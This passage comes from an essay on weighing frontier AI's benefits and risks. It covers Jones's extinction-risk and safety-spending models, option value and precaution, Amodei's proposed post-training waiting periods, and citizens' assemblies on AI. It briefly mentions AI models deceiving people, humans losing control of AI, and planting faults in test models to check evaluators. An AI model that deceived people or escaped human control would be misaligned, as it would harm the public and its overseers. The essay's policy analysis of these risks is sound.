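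Under logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today. The chance of extinction by then is about one in three. When γ is 2, the value of life rises much faster, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should not use the AI at all under either utility function. In the model, starting is worthwhile only if AI's growth rate is more than six times the annual risk. Jones deliberately chose a generous growth rate of 10%, and at 5% even a 1% annual risk would be too high.

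In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble at the start instead of facing a risk every year. Jones calculated the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
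|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones found the results from logarithmic utility unappealing because they justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. With stronger risk aversion, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. When γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 2, infinite consumption would raise today's welfare by a sixth, from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway.

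Longer lives change the answer because, unlike extra consumption, they do not lose value as people grow richer. Jones discounted the future at 1% a year, and the chance of dying reduces the value of future years in the same way. At today's death rate of 1% a year, a constant level of welfare is therefore worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 times its annual value. At half that death rate, it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 times. A 75% chance of getting 67 is worth about as much as a certain 50, so longer lives alone would justify up to a 25% chance of extinction.

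Caring more about the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case with infinite consumption and γ = 2, that risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stayed the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because many future people would also live longer. The second result assumes that people could not halve the death rate without accepting the risk from AI. If ordinary medical research would do it a few decades later, only the benefit during the years in between should be credited to AI.

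### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The first article compares using AI with not using it, whereas Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will develop AI and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000.

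The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculated that society should spend 15.8% of its output each year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If they count for as much as people alive today, the optimal share rises to 29.5%.

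Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%. In the main example, the first dollar spent on safety prevents roughly $3 of expected harm. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would prevent only about 30 cents, so society should spend nothing.

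The two articles could support different verdicts on the same technology. When γ is 2, a 5% chance of extinction is slightly too high to accept in exchange for 10% growth. If safety spending brought the risk down to 3%, AI would be worth the risk, as long as the spending did not use up the gains.

### Catastrophes and unequal gains

Adding up expected benefits and harms can give extreme results when one of the harms is extinction. If every possible future person counts, the loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in risk could justify ruinous sacrifices today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on that reasoning, but that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's main results also don't depend on concern for future generations.

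Others may think the calculation takes extinction too lightly. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk. He acknowledged that many people see extinction as worse. Economists can include this view by adding a penalty, but someone has to choose its size. If extinction is twice as bad as the loss of welfare in the model, the acceptable risk halves, from 4.9% to about 2.5% in the case with 10% growth and γ = 2.

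Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. In the drug-discovery example, an analyst could give the displaced workers' losses more weight, perhaps because a dollar matters more to someone who has lost a job. The result turns negative once each dollar the workers lose counts for more than $1.67 of the patients' gains. NICE's severity weights follow the same principle. NICE requires results to be shown with and without those weights, which would work here too.

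Differences in wealth are harder to deal with when the risk is extinction, because everyone faces the same risk but poorer people have more to gain from growth. When γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American, but only two and a half to someone who consumes half as much. At a 2% annual risk, the first person should refuse 10% growth and the second should accept it. But the second person should accept only if they would get richer themselves, and Jones's model assumes the same growth rate for everyone. If the owners of AI companies took most of the gains, poorer people would bear the same risk for little of the benefit. A credible assessment would have to estimate the gains separately for different groups.

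### Effects without prices and invented probabilities

Some important effects of frontier AI have no market price, such as changes in people's privacy, trust in what they read or control over their own lives. Even where prices exist, relying on them can lead an assessor to count a net harm as a benefit. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that harmful uses of AI, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, could raise national output by 2% while reducing welfare by 0.72%.

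Defenders of the method reply that leaving out an effect can amount to valuing it at zero. Economists can ask people what they would pay to keep their privacy, although answers to hypothetical questions may not match what people do. They can also add up the effects that have prices and report how large the unpriced effects would have to be to change the result. If the priced effects of an AI system came to a net benefit of $2 billion for a country of 50 million adults, the unpriced harms would have to average more than $40 per adult to outweigh it. People could then discuss whether the loss of privacy was that bad.

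A common unit works less well when people disagree about what makes life good. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave much of a good life unspecified. People who value work for its own sake, for example, may not accept any payment as a replacement for it. A table like the one medicines regulators use would at least list such a loss separately instead of combining it with everything else in a total.

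Invented probabilities are the most serious problem for a judgement of frontier AI. Jones called the annual risks in his first model "completely made up", and raising the risk from 1% to 2% changed the answer from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. A precise figure for net benefit could make a guess look like a measurement. Even for ordinary projects and medicines, assessors often get costs or effects wrong.

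One reply is that a decision to proceed depends on a view of the risk, even if nobody writes that view down. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, acknowledged that the numbers are hugely uncertain but urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. Jones's second model avoids inventing a probability. It gives the highest acceptable risk, which people can compare with their own estimates.

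But that limit depends on other disputed numbers. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If everyone accepted a 10% risk and a γ of 2, society should reject AI that brings only 10% growth, for which the limit is 4.9%, but accept AI that also halves the death rate, for which the limit is 29%. The verdict would depend on how much longer AI would help people live, which nobody has measured either.

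## Giving irreversible harm special weight

Supporters of precaution start by asking which mistakes could be reversed, a question decision makers can consider even when nobody has measured the chance of a disaster. A government that holds back a safe AI model loses some months of its benefits but can release it later. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can get them back. An expected-value calculation weights each harm by its probability, so a low enough guess at the probability makes the permanent mistake look small.

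Averages are a good guide to repeated decisions because the gains and losses even out, but they are a poor guide when one loss can end the series. If each of 50 releases carried a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%, yet an assessor who judged the releases one at a time might approve them all.

The probabilities of irreversible harms from frontier AI may not exist. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compared frontier AI with new medicines. Regulators who worry that a drug will harm the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so they only have to estimate how often it will happen. But many of the possible harms of frontier AI "have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warned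 of potentially irreversible harms whose probability experts disagree about, and added that early design choices can shape a technology's path for a long time.

### The precautionary principle in law

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, governments need not wait for proof of harm before they act. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The United Nations climate convention, a binding treaty from the same year, has similar wording. The European Union's treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy but do not define it. The weak form leaves open how much governments should spend and whether they should stop anything.

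The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who propose a risky activity. Under the UN General Assembly's non-binding World Charter for Nature (1982), they should show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature, and the activity should not proceed if its possible adverse effects are not fully understood. Binding law applies a similar rule to some products. A drug company, for example, has to make the case for its medicine before selling it. For frontier AI, the strong form would require developers to demonstrate safety before a release, while the weak form would only let a government act before anyone had demonstrated danger.

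Under World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health, a country may provisionally restrict imports as a precaution when the evidence is insufficient, but it must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Economists had reached a similar idea two decades earlier.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build next year, but one who builds cannot restore the wilderness. When more information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value, called option value, even to a person who does not mind risk. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average leaves out this value, and so approves irreversible projects too readily.

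Suppose releasing an AI model is worth +10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is unsafe, and it has an 8% chance of being unsafe. The developer can release it now, or wait one period and lose 1. These numbers are invented.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 1.2 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.92 × 10 − 1 | 8.2 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then release | 1.2 − 1 | 0.2 |
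| Wait and expose one unsafe case in ten | 0.92 × 10 − 0.072 × 100 − 1 | 1.0 |

Releasing the model now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its value, 1.2, is above zero. But if waiting reveals whether the model is safe, the developer can release it if it is and drop it if it is not, which is worth 8.2. Waiting without learning anything is worth only 0.2, so the option value is 8. If waiting exposes only one in ten unsafe cases, it is worth 1.0, and releasing now is still better. The break-even point is one in eight. Precaution is therefore worthwhile only to the extent that delay produces knowledge, and a regulator who proposes a delay should be able to say what people will learn during it.

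The case for waiting in this example depends on the harm being permanent. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe model after a loss of only 5, releasing now would be worth 8.8, more than the 8.2 from a perfectly informative wait. Tests can also wrongly reject safe models. With permanent harm, a wait that exposed half of the unsafe models but stopped a fifth of the safe ones would be worth about 2.4, still more than releasing now but far less than 8.2.

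The example also shows how people who disagree about the probability can agree on the decision. Waiting, if it would fully reveal whether the model is safe, is better than immediate release whenever the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 1%, so someone who puts that chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% could both vote to wait.

### Adopting a technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to a technology that can spread through a whole economy. In their model, every sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so a disaster does more harm the later it comes.

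Society learns by watching. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. After t years without one, the probability is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming (μ₀) is 20%, and its yearly arrival rate (λ) is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed yearly damages of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. With the old technology growing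 at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years.

If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption for two reasons. It increases the eventual damage, and it puts most of the benefits far in the future, so waiting a few years loses little of them. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output from the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

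Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector, equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore, would correct both problems. In the 2.6% case, if firms bear only the square root of the social damage, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the tax on the most dangerous sector would start at about 99% of its output, which is close to a ban. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change the order, so a government that lacks the information to set separate taxes could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others free to adopt it.

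The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stressed how uncertain the inputs are. A larger doubt concerns the model's assumption that knowledge arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, so that delay reduces output but never slows learning. Collingridge's account of the car suggests that learning does depend on use, since nobody could have learned about smog from a few hundred vehicles. If people discover harms mainly through use, delaying adoption also delays their discovery, and the better policy may be early trials in a few sectors that could still switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman left such experiments to future work.

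### Choosing without an agreed probability

The model still needs a starting probability. Robust decision making is a method that works without one. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed it for long-term problems such as climate change and water supply. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and simulate it again. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

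In the release example, "wait" means waiting and then releasing the model unless a problem appears. Suppose waiting exposes half of the unsafe cases, and experts' estimates of the chance that the model is unsafe range from 1% to 20%.

| Policy | Value at 1% | Value at 8% | Value at 20% | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8.9 | 1.2 | −12 | 12 |
| Wait | 8.4 | 4.2 | −3 | 3 |
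| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |

Waiting is the best policy only in the middle column, but it is never more than 3 worse than the best policy. The analysts could also report that waiting is worse than never releasing if the chance of an unsafe model is above 15%. The experts could then debate whether the chance is above 15%, which is a narrower question than its exact value.

A computer can simulate only futures that someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues proposed that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already requires insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Writing more scenarios leaves fewer harms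 unimagined, though nobody can tell how many remain.

A government can also keep its options open by preparing to act before it decides whether to act. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* addresses a version of Collingridge's dilemma and recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, which is useful under both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. Building this capacity costs money but does not delay new medicines.

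### The case against delay

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. Neither choice is proven safe, so a rule against unproven risks forbids both. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks, usually those of the new thing. He did not object to the weak form of the principle, and he accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

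That narrower rule avoids the contradiction only if just one of the options risks catastrophe. People disagree about whether this is true of frontier AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which could also be hard to undo. Assessors cannot use a precautionary rule to choose between two feared catastrophes. They would have to estimate how likely each is, and whether a delay in one country would change what happens in another.

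Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used such deaths to argue for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Because everyone alive will eventually die, he compared developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people can expect about 40 more years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them, then launching it lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

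That conclusion depends largely on Bostrom's deliberate choice to count only people who are already alive. In 2003, when he also counted future generations, he argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, which leaves out the option of launching later.

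If a later launch is possible, Bostrom's argument also depends on how people use the delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. For people who care only about living to see a safe superintelligence, a year's delay would be worthwhile if safety research cut that chance below about 9.3%. Bostrom concluded that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, but he warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

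Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, made a different argument against precaution. He found that in many scenarios, holding companies liable for harm after it occurs works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability lets people use the technology and learn from it, and it gives companies a reason to be careful. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, and liability cannot compensate victims if there are no survivors to bring a claim. These limits suggest using liability for harms that money can repair and keeping advance restrictions for larger ones.

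### What the waiting periods of 2026 are for

We can now apply the test of what people would learn to real proposals to delay AI development. Amodei, whose company Anthropic is among the leading developers, thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much. He wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models provide rich evidence, and believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He changed his view of delay partly because he expects it to produce more knowledge.

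In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a significantly more capable model. During that time the developer could not use the model to improve the next generation, and an agency could lengthen the period. The stated purpose is to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. Amodei compared the proposal to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during those days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

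This design gives up fairly little, since the wait restricts only one use of the new model. But it also gains little time. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both results come from models by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, so they are not independent. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

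Critics disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland called the waiting period promising but believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, which would require an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants developers to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control and calculated that waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

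Anthropic has also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but the company's purpose was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Repairs can justify a delay even when nobody learns whether the model is dangerous. In the release example, if engineers used the wait to halve the chance of an unsafe model, from 8% to 4%, waiting would be worth 4.6, compared with 1.2 for releasing at once.

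The value of the 60 to 90 days is harder to estimate. A control rod helps if people use the slower pace to test the new model, repair it or decide whether to go on, and the benefit depends on how many dangerous models they would catch. An agency that could lengthen the wait would need that number to decide when to do so. The agency could begin to estimate it by planting known faults in test models and counting how many the evaluators find in 60 days.

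## Letting the affected public weigh benefits and harms

Even if an agency knew how many dangerous models a waiting period would catch, someone would still have to decide how long a delay to new medicines that protection would justify. OTA's analysts left such trade-offs to members of Congress, and economists settle them by pricing the benefits and harms. Organisers of participatory assessments put them to lay citizens or affected groups. They argue that weighing different kinds of benefits and harms is a value judgement, and that experts have no special authority over values.

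Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, pointed out that when the science is uncertain, a decision may depend largely on experts' values, which are no more valid than the public's. Experts' values differ from other people's in predictable ways. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, observed that experts are generally better educated and wealthier than the public, and tend to want more funding for their field and less government intervention in it. Inviting experts who disagree does not help if they all share those interests. He added that in disputes over hazardous waste or nuclear power, expert committees often discussed only measurable risks to health and nature, while residents also cared about community life and unequal power.

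Affected people also know things that analysts miss. In the drug-discovery example, an economist counted a loss of $150,000 for each job. The people who lost those jobs could describe harms that the figure leaves out, such as the effect on a town whose main employer closed its offices.

### A Danish consensus conference

In the late 1980s, the Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament and later lost its public funding, developed the consensus conference, a process Sclove described. The board chose subjects broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. By that standard, "AI" is too broad, but "AI agents that spend their users' money" would be about right.

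A steering committee oversaw the process. Its members had varied interests and might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and a campaigner. To find participants, the board advertised in newspapers or wrote to about 2,000 people chosen at random. Between 100 and 200 people usually replied with a letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. The board picked about 15 who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the subject or interest in it.

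The panel met for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members discussed a background paper with a neutral facilitator and began writing questions for experts. The board used these questions to choose the experts, who included ethicists and representatives of interested groups as well as scientists. At the second, the panel read more and refined its questions. The experts then prepared answers in plain language.

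A four-day public forum followed in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examined the experts in public and then sent them away. The panel spent the rest of that day and the next writing a 15- to 30-page report on what its members agreed on and where they still differed. On the last day, the experts could correct factual errors but not comment on the panel's judgements. The panel then presented its report to the press.

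Members of a 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals, for example, feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects, and that altered animals released into the wild could displace other species. But they saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields. They judged separate uses by separate standards rather than giving one answer for the whole technology.

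The reports were advisory, but some influenced policy. After conferences in the late 1980s, the Danish parliament limited genetic screening in hiring and insurance and banned irradiating any food except dry spices. A 1991 European Commission study found that Danes understood and supported their country's biotechnology policies more than other Europeans did theirs. Sclove, who has long campaigned for these methods, treated this as evidence that participation builds acceptance. The evidence is weak because Danes may have differed from other Europeans before the conferences began.

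### Bringing users into design and joining citizens to experts

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology, and his colleagues developed constructive technology assessment, which brings users and critics into the design of a technology. It aims to change the product while that is still easy, whereas a consensus conference produces a report for politicians and the public. The developers of a medical AI agent, for example, could let nurses and patients try a prototype, then use their feedback to change when the agent asks for permission. This would reveal some problems before the technology became entrenched, which would partly address the difficulty Collingridge described. But a company that runs the exercise can choose the participants, and people invited to improve a product may never get to ask whether anyone should build it.

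A consensus conference can also influence developers. Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, re-evaluated its research strategy in the early 1990s after a panel deplored designing animals to withstand factory farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases.

Sclove proposed a network of American universities, science museums and policy institutes, independent of government, that would combine citizens' judgement with expert assessment. Experts would brief the citizens and use their questions to decide what to study next. He estimated that participatory projects take between two and twelve months, compared with about two years for an OTA report.

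### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

The British government tried participation on a much larger scale in 2003, when it was deciding whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops. It ran a public debate called "GM Nation?" alongside scientific and economic reviews, and pledged to take the public's views into account.

Organisers first held nine workshops, eight of them with people not already active on the issue, to find out how the public saw the subject. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July. About 1,000 people attended six large meetings, and local councils and voluntary groups held hundreds of smaller ones. In all, an estimated 20,000 people took part in meetings, and the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires on paper and online.

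Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so the organisers also recruited ten groups, totalling 77 people, as a check on the open debate. These groups roughly reflected the population and excluded people already involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings the members researched the subject themselves and kept diaries. The official evaluators also commissioned a survey of 1,363 people just after the debate.

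| Participants | How they came to take part | Views on GM |
|---|---|---|
| 36,553 questionnaires from the open debate | Chose to respond | Just over half wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances |
| 77 people in ten groups | Organisers recruited a cross-section of the public | More doubtful, and preferred delay to a permanent ban |
| 1,363 people in a survey | Interviewers questioned a representative sample at home | 36% opposed GM food |

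The last figure comes from FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The questions about crops and food differed, so the gap between 36% and just over half is only a rough measure of how unrepresentative the open debate was. The evaluators still concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than it had appeared in the debate. Many people had mixed feelings. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85% of those surveyed thought too little was known about long-term health effects, while 45% thought the crops could benefit consumers and 56% thought they could benefit people in developing countries.

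The recruited groups also became more convinced of possible medical benefits and more worried about the risks over the two weeks, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The increased worry would be unexpected if people opposed a technology only because they lacked information. The groups did agree with the open meetings that Britain should not grow the crops commercially yet.

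The debate had a budget of £500,000 and a timetable that most observers thought too short. Because the scientific and economic reviews ran at the same time as the debate, participants had to weigh benefits and harms largely without the reviews' findings. The government had not explained how the debate would affect its decision, and some participants suspected it had already decided. The evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, called the process innovative but found important flaws in it. Even so, 34% of the public in the evaluators' survey thought debates of this kind would be very useful for other new technologies, and 43% thought they would be fairly useful, according to Pidgeon (2004).

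### Citizens deliberate about AI

Organisers of recent deliberations on AI have recruited participants instead of holding open meetings. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a citizens' assembly that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the population.

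The weighting corrected part of the bias from relying on volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but 38% of the assembly. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly. All 40 members were enthusiastic about spending two weekends discussing AI, and no lottery could correct for that.

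The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical practice. They summed up their view of AI as "good servant, bad master". The 39 who answered a final questionnaire reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The organisers called the proposals a working basis for further discussion, and no public authority had promised to act on them.

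Also in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents. Organisers of such polls survey a sample of the public before and after participants read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as an agent asking for approval before it completes an action. Meta, Microsoft and other companies collaborated on the project, which makes it similar to constructive assessment. An executive at the AI company Cohere said the results underscored the importance of work Cohere was already doing. The lab did not report that any company had changed a product.

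Neither group judged net benefit, because nobody asked them to. The Swiss assembly proposed policies, and the Stanford participants discussed the conditions for using agents. Their answers are still useful to an assessor, since requiring human approval, for example, changes both what an agent can do and the harm it can cause.

### Why a survey answer is not an assessment

Pollsters ask directly about net benefit, and in the Quinnipiac poll described earlier most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. The Swiss respondents were more evenly divided, with 37% positive about AI's impact on society, 31% negative and 30% neutral.

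These answers don't settle most of the choices that a claim about net benefit requires. Two respondents who agree about every fact and value could still give opposite answers if one is thinking of lay-offs over the next five years and the other of medicines over the next twenty. The Swiss survey also left much of the weighing undone. In it, 63% agreed that AI makes life simpler and 69% considered it a serious threat to privacy, so at least 32% held both views. The survey did not ask them how much convenience would make up for a given loss of privacy. And 53% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI.

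A survey of experts is not an assessment either, because it collects their conclusions without testing their reasons. This applies to the survey that Jones cited, even though the AI researchers in it know more about the technology than the public does.

Surveys are much better than small panels at showing how common a view is. Carnegie California (2025), for example, compared political groups across the state and found substantial agreement on AI between Republicans and Democrats. An assessor could use a survey to find out what people believe and a panel to find out what they conclude after hearing the evidence.

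### Framing, small panels and weak influence

Organisers can influence a panel's conclusions through their choice of question, briefing papers and experts. The university that hosted the Swiss assembly develops AI, and the head of its AI centre gave the first expert talk. The assembly's proposals included long-term funding for AI research, with the university as an example recipient. The participants may well have reached this view independently, and they rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But participants who are new to a subject can't easily tell what the organisers have left out.

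The direction in which opinions move does not show whether the framing was fair. Arnesen, Tai and Serban's *Deliberation and AI Optimism* notes that earlier research found deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI, while the recruited groups in "GM Nation?" became more worried about risks. Either change could result from learning or from biased material. Comparison groups help to rule out a third explanation, that the news changed everyone's mind. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law compared 202 participants across the country with 273 people who had not deliberated (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). To detect biased briefings, organisers could give two randomly assigned panels material from different teams, one chosen by AI developers and the other by their critics. If both panels reached the same conclusion, the briefings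 would be unlikely to explain it.

A small panel can also misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 40% of the population would support a policy after hearing the evidence. A randomly chosen panel of 15 would still have a majority in favour about 21% of the time, compared with about 7% for a panel of 40 and well under 1% for a panel of 200. Organisers could instead hold several small panels, since the chance that three independent panels of 15 would all have the wrong majority is about 1%. This assumes random selection, and extra panels would not correct errors in their shared briefings. Even when a panel is too small to represent public opinion, its reasons may still be useful, because politicians can examine them regardless of the size of the vote.

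Critics also doubt that assessors can include the public without weakening the scientific work, a concern reported in Europäische Akademie's (2004) review of European technology assessment. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* addresses this concern by dividing the tasks. Citizens would decide what society values and how much risk it should accept, and later review whether institutions had respected those decisions. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because that work requires speed and sometimes secrecy.

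The release example in the previous section shows how this could work. The model had an 8% chance of being unsafe and was worth +10 if safe. Releasing it at once is better than never releasing it if an unsafe model would do less than 115 units of harm, which is 11.5 times the benefit of a safe one. Experts would estimate the 8% and describe the possible harm. A panel would then judge whether that harm was more than 11.5 times as bad as the benefit was good.

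Public input has a poor record of influencing decisions. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which in some areas gave less biased answers than the standard model. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published for its models in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore criticised Anthropic for this and urged it to open the next revision to the public.

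Making a panel's verdict binding would create another problem, because voters cannot remove the panel's members. A government could instead promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly and explain any refusal. The Irish government could do this for the citizens' assembly on AI that a parliamentary committee recommended in June (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

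### People abroad and people not yet born

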